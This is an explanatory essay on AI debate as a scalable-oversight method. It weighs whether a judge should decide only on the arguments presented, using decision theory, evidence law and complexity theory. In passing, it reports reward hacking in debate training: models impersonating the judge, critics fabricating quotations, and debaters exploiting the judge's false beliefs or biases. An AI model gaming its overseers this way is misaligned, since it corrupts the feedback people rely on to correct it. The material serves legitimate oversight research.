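# Should an AI debate judge decide only on the arguments presented?

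## How debate works and where the judge's own knowledge enters

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI system, decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method to address scalable oversight, the problem of how a supervisor can give accurate feedback to a system that knows more, or reasons better, than the supervisor does.

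Much of the training that shapes a model's behaviour depends on somebody's judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. Irving and colleagues distinguish between tasks a person can demonstrate, tasks a person can't perform but can recognise when done well, such as a robot doing a backflip, and tasks where the flaws in an answer are too subtle for the person to notice. On this last kind, people begin to rate highly whatever looks right. Asking the system to explain itself may not help, because people may also be unable to check a superhuman system's justifications, as Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) note in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a reason to expect such flaws, which is that optimisation tends to leave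 behind the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Debate gives the job of finding flaws to a second system as capable as the first. Irving and colleagues compare it to Go. A novice can't grade a single move by a champion program, but can have two copies of the program play out the rest of the game and then count the score.

### A debate, step by step

In the original protocol, both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), so each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning. The record is everything the judge is given, which consists of the question, the answers, the arguments and any evidence.

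Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side believes that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. Neither agent has listed all the merits of either place, but Irving and colleagues hope that one line of argument, chosen by two strong opponents who each want to expose the other's weakest point, can stand in for all the arguments they might have had. Complexity theory supports that hope for an idealised form of debate, but in practice it depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

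In this story, whether two weeks is soon enough depends on a departure date that neither agent mentioned, so the judge had to supply it. A debate narrows a dispute to a statement that the judge can assess, and the judge assesses it partly with facts from outside the record. Those facts come from the judge's background knowledge, which is everything it believes or can recall that nobody has presented to it.

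The judge's background knowledge can also get in the way. Irving and colleagues worry about a debate in which Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, and Bob's rebuttal may depend on premises that both agents accept but the judge doesn't. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already think. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier that could help a judge who can check facts but doesn't know where to look, but could make a judge who favors agreeable evidence worse.

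Later versions of debate change the rules, and some changes affect how much the debaters learn about the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge also takes turns, asking questions and posting its current probabilities where both debaters can read them. A debater who sees the judge leaning the wrong way can ask why. In other designs, the judge stays silent until the verdict. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution and a critic agrees or disagrees with it, so neither has to defend a position it thinks is false.

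### The verdict as an answer and as a reward

If someone holds a debate only to find out the answer to a question, what matters is whether the verdict is right.

The other use, which Irving and colleagues mainly had in mind, is training. The verdict becomes a reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned it more likely. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, a critic attacks it, and a judge model votes eight times. If six votes favour the solution, the model that wrote it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The process repeats over many problems. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate, and that answer should by then be one that would survive a debate.

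The two uses place different demands on the judge. A confined judge must decide on the record alone, while an open judge may use anything it knows without having to say so. When the verdict is an answer, the argument for an open judge is that a remembered fact helps whenever it is more reliable than what the debaters supplied, and a false memory leads to only one wrong answer.

When the verdict is used as a reward, a model can learn to take advantage of mistakes that the judge makes regularly. Winning with a wrong answer by playing on the judge's known errors or biases is called judge exploitation. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model against a fixed judge with no critic present, and it began to use authoritative language and insert commentary that impersonated the judge. An open judge with a fixed false belief is easy to exploit, because a debater can benefit from agreeing with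 the belief without arguing for it. Elasky and colleagues observe that rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

That last point also counts against confinement, because a judge barred from using what it knows will accept falsehoods that the opponent fails to challenge, and training will reinforce those too. Confinement therefore depends on the opponent's ability to catch errors. Training should in principle improve that ability, since the opponent gets more reward for catching errors, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that their critics also learned to nitpick and, when facing a deliberately weakened judge, to fabricate quotations. Using verdicts as rewards thus strengthens the case for keeping the judge's private beliefs out of them, provided that the debaters can be relied on to bring in the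 relevant facts. Whoever judges, the safety argument of Buhl and colleagues assumes that the human judgements at the bottom of the process reward correct answers reliably enough.

### Consultancy, or debate without an opponent

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single AI system (or, in their main experiments, a single person) argues for one answer, and the judge can question the consultant. The experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. The consultant gets twice as much space as a debater, so that the judge reads about the same amount of argument per round in both setups.

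Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of learning from human feedback, in which a non-expert rates an expert who may be misleading them and no one else takes part. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that ordinary users are already in a consultancy when they decide whether to accept one model's answer. Because forcing the consultant to lie half the time makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat, some researchers prefer open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer.

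Confining the judge to the arguments presented would make little sense with a single consultant. If the consultant leaves out an awkward fact, the judge's only protection is its own background knowledge and questions. In a debate, an opponent can mention that fact and has an incentive to do so, which is why the judge could conceivably be told to rely on the record.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also had the judge answer each question directly, with no help from a stronger model. This shows how well the judge does with only its own knowledge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that without such a baseline, nobody can tell whether an accurate verdict came from the debate or from a judge who already knew the answer. Michael and colleagues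 avoided this problem by asking about science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. That is good experimental practice, but because their judges had almost no relevant knowledge, the results can't settle what a judge should do with such knowledge.

### What a language model brings to the bench

The original proposal imagined a human judge. In practice the judge is often a language model, and usually a weaker one than the debaters.

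Debate training uses AI judges partly because it needs far more verdicts than people can supply. Irving and colleagues suggested that models trained to predict human verdicts could judge most debates. Even for a single study, Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. A weak model can also stand in for a person judging a superhuman system. Developers may end up using weaker models as judges in practice too, because when they train a new model they already have the previous one, which they have tested and trust to some extent. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues call this a natural way for AI development to proceed.

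A model judge can be weaker than the debaters and still know a great deal about the subject. Language models learn from an enormous body of text, and Michael and colleagues describe the information available to them as far beyond what any individual human supervisor knows. In a debate about contract law, enzyme chemistry or a programming library, a model judge will nearly always have an opinion, while a human judge often won't. The model's knowledge is stored in its numerical weights, usually without a record of where a given fact came from or when it was true.

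Some of what an AI judge has learned in training is false, and some is out of date because its training text stops at a cutoff date. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes models confidently writing code that uses software library functions removed or changed after the cutoff. The older models tested sometimes did this even when given a description of the change.

A later training cutoff doesn't fix this, because the training text mixes many versions of the same library. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three popular Python libraries. The models were less accurate on functions that had changed between versions. Naming the required version in the prompt brought no measurable improvement, but supplying the documentation did. The models ran without tools or extended reasoning, which a real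 judge might have. But a model looks something up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge, and Cipollone and colleagues stress that this kind of error comes with no sign of a gap.

The judge may also make the same mistakes as the debaters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors grow more alike as the models grow more capable. It is less clear whether taking the judge from a different company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using multiple-choice questions, found that errors overlapped substantially more between models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which examined models acting as judges, found about as much overlap across providers as within one. The later paper is the safer guide for debate because it studied judging itself, and it suggests that a judge from a different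 company may not help much.

If the judge and both debaters believe the same falsehood, both kinds of judge will miss it. Neither debater will contest it, so the confined judge will accept it from the record, and the open judge will accept it because it already believes it. The choice between the two designs matters when the judge believes something the debaters don't.

### An invented example: the thread-safety dispute

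Suppose a company wants to know whether a patch to its billing software is safe to install. With the patch, several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) call the same function from an outside library. A function is thread-safe if simultaneous calls can't corrupt each other's data.

Alice argues that the patch is safe, partly because the function is thread-safe. Bob argues that the patch is unsafe because it sets too short a time limit. Alice answers this objection well, and Bob never contests her claim about the function. The judge, a language model one generation older than the debaters, recalls warnings in its training text that the function is not thread-safe. But a newer version of the library may have fixed the problem, and the record doesn't give the version.

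A judge confined to the arguments presented rules for Alice. If the old warning still holds, the company installs a patch that scrambles its invoices, even though the judge knew the decisive fact. A judge free to use its own knowledge rules for Bob, for a reason Bob never raised. If the library has changed since the warning, the company discards a sound patch, and Alice had no chance to say which version was in use. If the verdict then also serves as a training reward, Alice has lost despite telling the truth, and training pushes her towards guessing what the judge remembers.

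Bob's silence is itself a clue. Irving and colleagues describe a game about a hidden image in which either player can expose a lie by revealing a single pixel. They treat a player's failure to do so as an admission that the other player is telling the truth. Bob stood to gain from any flaw in the patch, so by the same reasoning he kept quiet because the function is fine. This inference works only if Bob knew the facts. If his training text is more recent than the judge's, his silence is decent evidence that the library has changed. If he just overlooked the point, his silence isn't evidence of anything, and the judge can't tell from the transcript whether he knew or overlooked it.

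The judge also has options between ignoring its memory and silently acting on it. Under a disclosure requirement, it would tell both debaters what it recalls and hear their responses before relying on it. It could look up the library's release notes. Or its instructions could allow some outside facts and exclude others. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues set a rule of this last kind for the solutions in their experiments. An author could use well-known undergraduate mathematics without proof, but the judge was to reject a solution that cited an advanced result without proving it.

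Courts have long had to decide what a judge may do with knowledge that neither side supplied. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a short introduction published with the original proposal, likens the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury. Irving and colleagues thought that a better understanding of when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing debates. They also noted that in their game, unlike in a trial, both sides may choose what to argue, and may even argue for the same thing. Three legal ideas bear on Alice and Bob's dispute. Under the principle of party presentation, the parties frame the issues and the court decides only those. Judicial notice allows a court to accept a fact without evidence because nobody could reasonably dispute it. In inquisitorial procedure, the judge leads the inquiry, questioning witnesses and seeking evidence that the parties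 haven't offered.

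## Kinds of background knowledge, and the argument for using all of it

An instruction to decide only on the arguments presented doesn't specify what the judge must ignore. The judge in the thread-safety dispute has at least seven kinds of resources that neither Alice nor Bob gave it. It would make sense to ban some of them but absurd to ban others.

### What a ban could cover

A judge has to use its knowledge of language and logic. To follow Alice, it must know what "thread-safe" means and see that her argument fails if the function corrupts data. Without this knowledge, it couldn't understand the debate record or even the instruction to ignore outside knowledge. The debaters can't supply this knowledge during the debate. If Alice had to state every rule of inference she relied on, the judge would need a further rule for applying those rules, and so on, and she would never get to discuss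 the patch.

General facts are about how the world works, not about this dispute. The judge knows that corrupted billing data produces wrong invoices and that libraries change from version to version. Neither debater mentions this, because each expects the judge to know it. General facts also determine which parts of the record matter. Risinger (2010), in *Inquiry, Relevance, Rules of Exclusion, and Evidentiary Reform*, borrows an example about a man accused of a shooting in which the police never found a bullet. Evidence that he works with extremely cold substances looks irrelevant, unless the listener has reason to think that someone could freeze a gas into a bullet, fire it from an air gun and let it turn back into gas. Risinger concludes that whether something counts as information depends on who is processing it. A judge without general facts would therefore learn less from the same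 record. General facts are also hard to separate from knowledge of language, since anyone who understands "thread-safe" already knows something about computers.

It is more natural to ban the judge from using facts about the case, because a single one can decide the dispute. For example, the judge might remember a warning about the very function in dispute.

A judge can think of an objection that neither debater raised without using any outside fact. Suppose the record includes the patch's code, which retries a failed payment without checking whether the first attempt went through. The judge could work out from the code alone that some customers will pay twice. Neither debater argued this point, and Alice hasn't had a chance to answer it. A ban on outside facts would let the judge rely on the objection, but a ban on outside arguments would not.

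The judge may also hold a prior belief about the answer. It may think that patches adding threads to billing software usually go wrong, and so start out 70% confident that this one is unsafe. That confidence could be a fair summary of thousands of partly remembered cases, or it could be a habit that no evidence supports. Alice can respond to a warning about a specific function, but she can't say much to rebut a probability given without reasons.

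A judge can check a presented claim using its own abilities, without bringing in new information. Bob says the patch's 200-millisecond time limit is too short because the patch makes three calls in a row of 90 milliseconds each. The judge adds them up and gets 270. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only where the judge treated the critic's speeches as claims to verify, so a ban on background knowledge that also covered this kind of checking would probably do harm. The boundary between checking and remembering is gradual, though. The judge is checking Alice's claim when it reads the function's source code in the record, but it is using a fact about the case when it compares her claim with a warning it remembers.

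Finally, the judge could look up things it doesn't yet know, for instance in the library's release notes. Unlike the judge's memory, the release notes have a date and a version number, and both debaters can read them.

### Four designs and a duty to disclose

A judge confined to the debaters' arguments can't set aside its language and logic, and it needs many general facts to follow an argument. A workable rule therefore lets the judge check what the debaters said, but forbids it from using remembered facts about the case, raising its own objections or relying on any prior leaning. Risinger distinguishes free proof, the freedom to put forward any material, from free inference, the freedom to evaluate that material however seems best. A confined judge keeps most of its free inference but can't add material of its own.

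An open judge has none of these restrictions. A notice rule, like judicial notice in court, lets the judge use outside facts only if they are not reasonably open to dispute. The judge could use the number of milliseconds in a second, for example, but not an old warning about a library that may have changed. An investigating judge may question the debaters, look things up and raise points itself.

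| | Confined | Open | Notice rule | Investigating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and logic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General facts | Where needed to follow the arguments | Yes | If beyond reasonable dispute | Yes |
| Facts about the case | No | Yes | If beyond reasonable dispute | Yes |
| Objections nobody raised | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prior belief about the answer | No | Yes | No | As a guide to what to ask |
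| Checking a presented claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Looking things up | No | Only with tools | To confirm a noticed fact | Yes |

A developer can add a disclosure requirement to any design except the confined judge, which has nothing to disclose. The requirement covers the judge's own arguments as well as outside facts, but it works better for some kinds of knowledge than others. If the judge says "I recall a warning about this function", Alice can name the version, and if it says "customers may pay twice", she can point to a safeguard elsewhere in the code. "I lean towards unsafe" gives her almost nothing to answer. Disclosure also takes an extra round and shows the debaters what the judge believes, which matters if they will face the same judge again.

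### The argument for using everything

There is a strong argument that a rational judge should be open. It runs as follows:

1. The judge should give the verdict that has the highest expected value on its evidence.
2. Its evidence includes everything relevant that it knows, wherever that came from.
3. Consulting what it already knows costs next to nothing.
4. Free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision.

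A judge that ignores its background knowledge therefore does no better than one that uses it, and sometimes does worse.

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out a requirement of total evidence, under which anyone who applies probabilities to a real question should base them on all the relevant evidence available. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts a 1931 example that shows why the requirement needs stating. A card drawn from an ordinary pack lies face down, and the chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. Someone then notices a mark on its back and knows that only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards. Each figure is correct relative to the evidence behind it, so the laws of probability alone don't determine which one to bet on. Carnap therefore treated his requirement as part of the methodology of induction, according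 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*.

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked what makes the better-informed figure the better guide. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a short proof, which Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had each anticipated in some form. Suppose an agent has to choose one of several acts and can first make a free observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. If it chooses without looking, it has to pick a single act to cover every possible result. If it looks first, it can choose the best act for whichever result turns up. In symbols, with EU for expected utility:

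$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j EU(A_j \mid E_k)\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k P(E_k)\,EU(A_j \mid E_k)$$

The left side is the value of looking before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing without looking. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that looks can always ignore what it saw. The left side is larger only if some result would change the choice.

Carnap's requirement concerns evidence the agent already has, whereas Good's proof is about gathering more. Good replied that evidence in hand is like a file, and that opening the file is itself an observation. The comparison fits a language model fairly well, since recalling what its training text contained about a library takes only a little computation.

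Even so, few judges could comply fully. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, gives the example of estimating whether a man called Jones will live another fifteen years. Someone who knows Jones personally may be unable to state everything relevant they know about him. This is even harder for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

Good's theorem also depends on some conditions. The observation must be free, and making it must not change what the acts are worth. The agent must update its beliefs by the rules of probability and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. The expected utility in the theorem is the agent's own estimate, calculated from its own probabilities. Hosiasson's paper had already distinguished that estimate from actual success. In its repeated betting problem, a better-informed bettor actually wins at least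 as much if the bettor's probabilities match the true frequencies. Without that condition, Hosiasson could show only that the bettor expects to do at least as well.

This last point matters because the developer, not the judge, decides whether to impose a ban, and the developer may know that the judge's memory is less reliable than the judge thinks.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the judge has to choose between two answers that are equally likely at the outset. The record points to the right answer 75% of the time, and the judge's own belief is right 70% of the time. Errors in one are independent of errors in the other.

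Both are right in 52.5% of cases (0.75 × 0.70) and both are wrong in 7.5% (0.25 × 0.30), so they agree in 60% of cases. When they agree, they are right 87.5% of the time (52.5/60). When they conflict, which happens in the other 40% of cases, the record is right 56.25% of the time (22.5/40).

A judge that follows the record whenever it conflicts with the judge's own belief is right 75% of the time overall, compared with 70% for one that follows its own belief. The best the open judge can do is therefore 75%, the same as a confined judge that never consults its memory. Good's inequality becomes an equality here because the judge's belief is always weaker evidence than the record, so it never changes the verdict.

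Consulting background knowledge still helps the open judge tell which of its verdicts are more reliable. They are 87.5% reliable when that knowledge agrees with the arguments and barely better than chance when the two conflict, while the confined judge has to treat all its verdicts as 75% reliable. If a perfectly accurate human expert reviewed only the conflicts, overall accuracy would rise to 92.5%, compared with 85% if the expert reviewed the same number of cases picked at random.

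A judge whose memory is right 70% of the time overall could be more accurate if it knew when to trust that memory. Suppose that in half of all cases it remembers the subject well and is right 90% of the time, and in the other half it guesses and is right 50% of the time. If it could tell the two apart, it would rely on its memory in the first half and the record in the second, and would be right 82.5% of the time. So the case for an open judge depends largely on whether the judge can tell when it knows something. Cipollone and colleagues' work on software libraries is discouraging, because nothing marked the outdated knowledge they studied as outdated.

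### When the judge trusts itself too much

Suppose the judge's belief is right 70% of the time, but the judge thinks the figure is 90%. It now sides with its own belief in every conflict, so it is right 70% of the time, five points worse than if it had never consulted its memory. Given its estimate, it has followed Good's advice perfectly. In this example, any self-estimate above 75% causes the same loss.

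Lawyers have argued for two centuries about whether to shield a fact-finder from relevant material for this kind of reason. *The Pursuit of Truth and the Justification in Legal Fact-Finding* (Lee, 2025) describes Jeremy Bentham's view that the fact-finder should see all relevant evidence and weigh it freely, unless including it would cause a greater injustice, such as excessive delay or expense. Lee contrasts this with the view of the legal scholar Mirjan Damaška, who stresses the cognitive and institutional limits on what fact-finders can do with evidence. Lee agrees with much of this criticism and argues that unregulated reasoning often amplifies bias instead of correcting it.

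American law takes a middle position. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a court exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value. The usual explanation is that jurors need protection from their own mistakes. According to *An Outsider's View of Common Law Evidence*, many scholars and judges accept the jurist James Bradley Thayer's view that evidence law is the "child of the jury system". Allen, Pardo and colleagues (2025) dispute the usual explanation in *Minimal Rationality and The Law of Evidence*. They argue that the law requires only minimal rationality and doesn't try to maximise it by managing jurors' weaknesses.

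Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012), in *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*, raise a practical difficulty with the protective view, which is how to tell sensible updating from undue bias. This is almost impossible with a jury, but the developer of an AI judge can at least try, by running the judge on thousands of questions with known answers and comparing its confidence with how often it is right. However, people most need debate for questions without known answers, and a judge that is well calibrated on the test questions may not be well calibrated on those.

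Lester and colleagues offer a different justification for exclusion, which applies even to a rational juror, provided the juror finds evidence tiring to process. Suppose the juror must decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles per hour, when any speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The juror loses 100 points for a wrong ruling. One piece of evidence takes 5 points of effort to process and shows whether the speed was between 0 and 20. Another takes 35 and shows whether it was between 10 and 50. Using both would guarantee a correct ruling, but a juror who counts the effort uses only the easy evidence and rules wrongly 30% of the time. If the court excludes the easy evidence, the juror finds the hard evidence worth studying, and the error rate falls to 10%.

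Recalling a fact takes an AI judge much less reasoning than working through a long derivation in the record. A judge that can do only a limited amount of reasoning might recall a warning, decide the case on it and never trace the code. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that evidence takes no effort to obtain and that the agent takes all of it into account. Whether AI judges behave like Lester and colleagues' juror is an empirical question. Something similar happened in two of the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, where judges checked the solution much less often once a critic's opinion of it was available. But that opinion was in the record, so confining the judge to the record wouldn't have removed it.

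### When the judge and the debaters share errors

The 75/70 example assumed that errors in the record and errors in the judge's belief are independent. They won't be if both come from language models trained on much the same text. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that errors were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain why more capable models make more similar errors.

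*Agreement Overstates Evidence* puts the average correlation between the errors of ten AI judges at 0.21, where 0 would mean independence. This is only a rough guide to the correlation between a judge's errors and those of a debate record, which the figure doesn't measure. With the same correlation in the 75/70 example, the record and the belief would be right about 83% of the time when they agree, instead of 87.5%. Both would be wrong in nearly 12% of all cases, up from 7.5%.

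Following the record would still give 75% accuracy, so the verdicts get no worse. But the judge's belief becomes less useful for setting confidence and deciding which cases to escalate. When the record and the judge's belief share an error, they agree, so nobody sends the case to a human. Even with a perfect reviewer for every conflict, overall accuracy would now reach 88% instead of 92.5%.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows how this can mislead. In up to 28% of its comparisons between AI systems, a test that treated every judge's vote as independent found a statistically significant winner, while a test that allowed for overlapping errors found none. The paper's remedy is to give less weight to agreement among judges whose errors are known to overlap. A developer could do the same for an open judge, after measuring how often it and the debaters make the same mistakes. Rule 403's reference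 to "needlessly presenting cumulative evidence" is a loose counterpart, although it is mostly about wasted time.

### When debaters know what the judge believes

A judge whose beliefs are right 70% of the time on average may be right much less often on the questions that come up in a debate, because a dishonest debater can choose what to lie about. Suppose Alice has ten false claims, any of which would win her the case, and there is an independent 30% chance that the judge already believes each one. The chance that the judge believes at least one of them is about 97%. If Alice knows which claims the judge believes, she can argue one of those, and the judge's average reliability does not protect against this.

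Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models adapt to a judge in this way. They first recorded the opinions of four models on 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They then described to each model a judge inclined towards the opposite view, and asked which side it wanted to defend before that judge. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge. This shows that models will adapt their position to a judge, at least when someone describes the judge to them, but not that they will lie about facts, since the questions had no correct answers. The models also argued more persuasively when they defended what they believed, which is somewhat encouraging for debate.

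Debaters who anticipate the judge also undermine Good's theorem directly. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a choice between a black box and a white box, with the option of looking out of the window beforehand to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes. If she expected you to look, she put one dollar in the black box and nothing in the white. If she expected you not to look, she put two dollars in the white box and nothing in the black. You think each prediction equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, which is worth a dollar on average. If you look, you become confident that she foresaw it and take the black box, which, by your estimate before looking, is worth fifty cents on average. (Schwarz assumes causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about.) Looking costs nothing and the weather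 is irrelevant, yet you do better not to look, because the predictor has acted on a guess about whether you would. Debaters who prepare their arguments for an open judge are much like the predictor.

Bull and Watson (2018) show in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* that even a perfectly rational judge can still be misled. They imagine a defendant accused of robbing a shop at 10 p.m., who has a video of himself at a stadium twenty miles away at 9:20. At face value the video favours innocence, although he could have driven fast. But his decision to show it is also evidence of what he knows, and how the jury interprets that decision depends on who it thinks would produce such a video. If an innocent man fears that the video will look like a contrived alibi, he may hold it back, while a guilty one shows it to a jury that thinks only innocent people would. The jury then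 moves in the wrong direction, although everyone has reasoned correctly from their beliefs about the others. Bull and Watson conclude that a court should exclude evidence when the guesswork about motives could outweigh its face value.

A judge's beliefs about how debaters behave are also background knowledge. The judge in the thread-safety dispute relies on them when it takes Bob's silence as a sign that the function is fine. Bull and Watson's reasoning suggests telling the judge not to draw that inference, even though it is relevant. Their model has only one litigant and assesses a rule by its worst outcome, so it only partly applies to debate, where an opponent may reveal what the other side held back.

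Confining the judge to the arguments presented removes one way for debaters to play to the judge's biases, but leaves others. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI-written debates about detective stories and say who was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a style aimed at a known human bias, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These styles moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The participants hadn't read the stories and the debaters couldn't bring in outside evidence, so the manipulation worked entirely through the arguments presented. An ordinary debater's style may have a smaller effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the manipulation had already changed the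 verdict of at least one AI judge.

### When verdicts train the next debaters

Good's theorem covers one decision at a time. In training, each verdict also changes the debaters who will write the next record, so the 75% in the example isn't fixed. Bull and Watson mention a more elaborate case in which the robber deliberately walks past the stadium camera before driving across town. They leave this case out of their model, which takes everything that happened before the trial as given. A model of debate training has to include this kind of strategic behavior, because the purpose of training is to change how the debaters behave.

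Kenton and colleagues found that their judge's verdicts matched the truth less well as training went on. A deliberately weakened judge started from a lower level, but when the solution's author could reply to the critic, its verdicts got worse no faster than the standard judge's did without that reply. The model trained under the weakened judge ended up nearly as accurate as the one trained under the standard judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the speed of the decline may matter more than the starting level. They compared strong and weak judges, not open and confined ones. But if the suggestion holds generally, an open judge that starts out a few points more accurate could still be the worse choice for training if debaters learn its false beliefs faster than they learn to get around a confined judge.

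A legal argument about incentives, which Lester and colleagues attribute to Sanchirico (2001), also applies to debate. Sanchirico was writing about evidence of a defendant's character. If a court wants to discourage crime, its verdicts should depend on what a potential wrongdoer can still affect by his actions. He can't change his past record, so a verdict that relies on it does less to deter him. The judge's prior belief plays a similar part in debate. If the experimenters assign a debater its side, nothing it says can change that prior belief, and a reward that reflects the belief teaches it little about arguing well. If the debater picks its own answer, it can respond to the judge's belief by picking whatever the judge already favours, which is harmless when the belief is true.

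Lester and colleagues point out that Sanchirico's argument works only if people can predict what the court will exclude, so it supports fixed rules. Their own model supports discretion, because whether a piece of evidence distracts the juror depends on the other evidence. A developer who wants the best answer to a single question has reason to let the judge decide case by case how far to trust its memory. A developer training debaters has reason to prefer a fixed rule that the debaters can learn. A developer doing both may need to give the same judge two sets of instructions.

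## What debate theory requires the judge to know

Mathematical work on debate shows that, under certain assumptions, a judge much weaker than the debaters can reach the right answer to a very hard question by checking one small step of the argument. The proofs assume that the judge gets that step right, which it can't always do from the debaters' words alone. It can be ignorant of nearly everything else, which is why the work seems at first to favour a judge confined to the debaters' arguments.

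### Narrowing a dispute to one step

The main result in Irving and colleagues' paper comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory it takes to solve them. A problem is in the class P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has supporting evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A sudoku solution, for example, is easy to check even when it is hard to find. PSPACE contains every problem an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

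In the model, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm H, and the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. Without any debate, H can answer only questions in P. If Alice may make one statement, H can settle questions in NP, because she can hand it the evidence. If Bob may then reply, Alice wins on question q when she has some statement x that survives every possible reply y:

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

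Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide any problem in PSPACE, because a standard theorem puts every such problem in this alternating form. Irving and colleagues conclude that for any PSPACE problem, a designer can choose a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play gives the right answer. The judge may be weak, but the designer has chosen it to suit that particular problem.

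One example is counting the primes below some enormous number, where there are too many numbers for anyone to check the total directly. In a small version, the range from 0 to 15 contains six primes, but Alice claims seven. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, so she claims four primes from 0 to 7, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, where there are really two. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice divides it again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the range from 12 to 15. She then claims one prime in 12 and 13 and another in 14 and 15. Bob challenges the last pair, so Alice has to name the prime, and she says 15. The judge finds that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses.

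The judge has done four additions and tested one number. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would take about a thousand rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

At that point the judge can't rely on what the debaters say. Alice says that 15 is prime and Bob says that it isn't, so the judge has to do the division. A judge that wrongly believed 15 was prime would rule for Alice. Alice chooses where to put the extra prime, so she needs the judge to be wrong about only one number in the range.

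### Two worlds, one transcript

The judge could test 15 without any information from outside the debate, because arithmetic, unlike the thread safety of a library function, doesn't depend on how the world happens to be.

Suppose that this time Bob does contest Alice's claim that the function is thread-safe, and that the judge's verdict depends only on the words of the debate. In one possible world the function is thread-safe, so Alice is telling the truth and Bob is lying. In another it isn't, so Alice is lying and Bob is telling the truth, but both say exactly what they said in the first world. Because the transcripts are identical, the judge must give the same verdict in both worlds, and either verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", will be wrong in one of them. If the two worlds are equally likely, no rule for reading transcripts can be right more than half the time on debates like this one. More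 rounds or a cleverer judge won't help as long as the liar can match whatever the honest debater would have said. Irving and colleagues similarly point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever shows the coin.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal version of this argument. It considers a yes-or-no question about a string of n bits, each of which can affect the answer. For any bit, there are then two strings that differ only at that bit and have opposite answers. The paper constructs a transcript that fits both strings by setting the debater who would be honest if the first string were the real one against the debater who would be honest if the second were. Each argues as it would if its string were real. A judge that never looks at the differing bit sees the same thing in both cases, so it gets one of them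 wrong.

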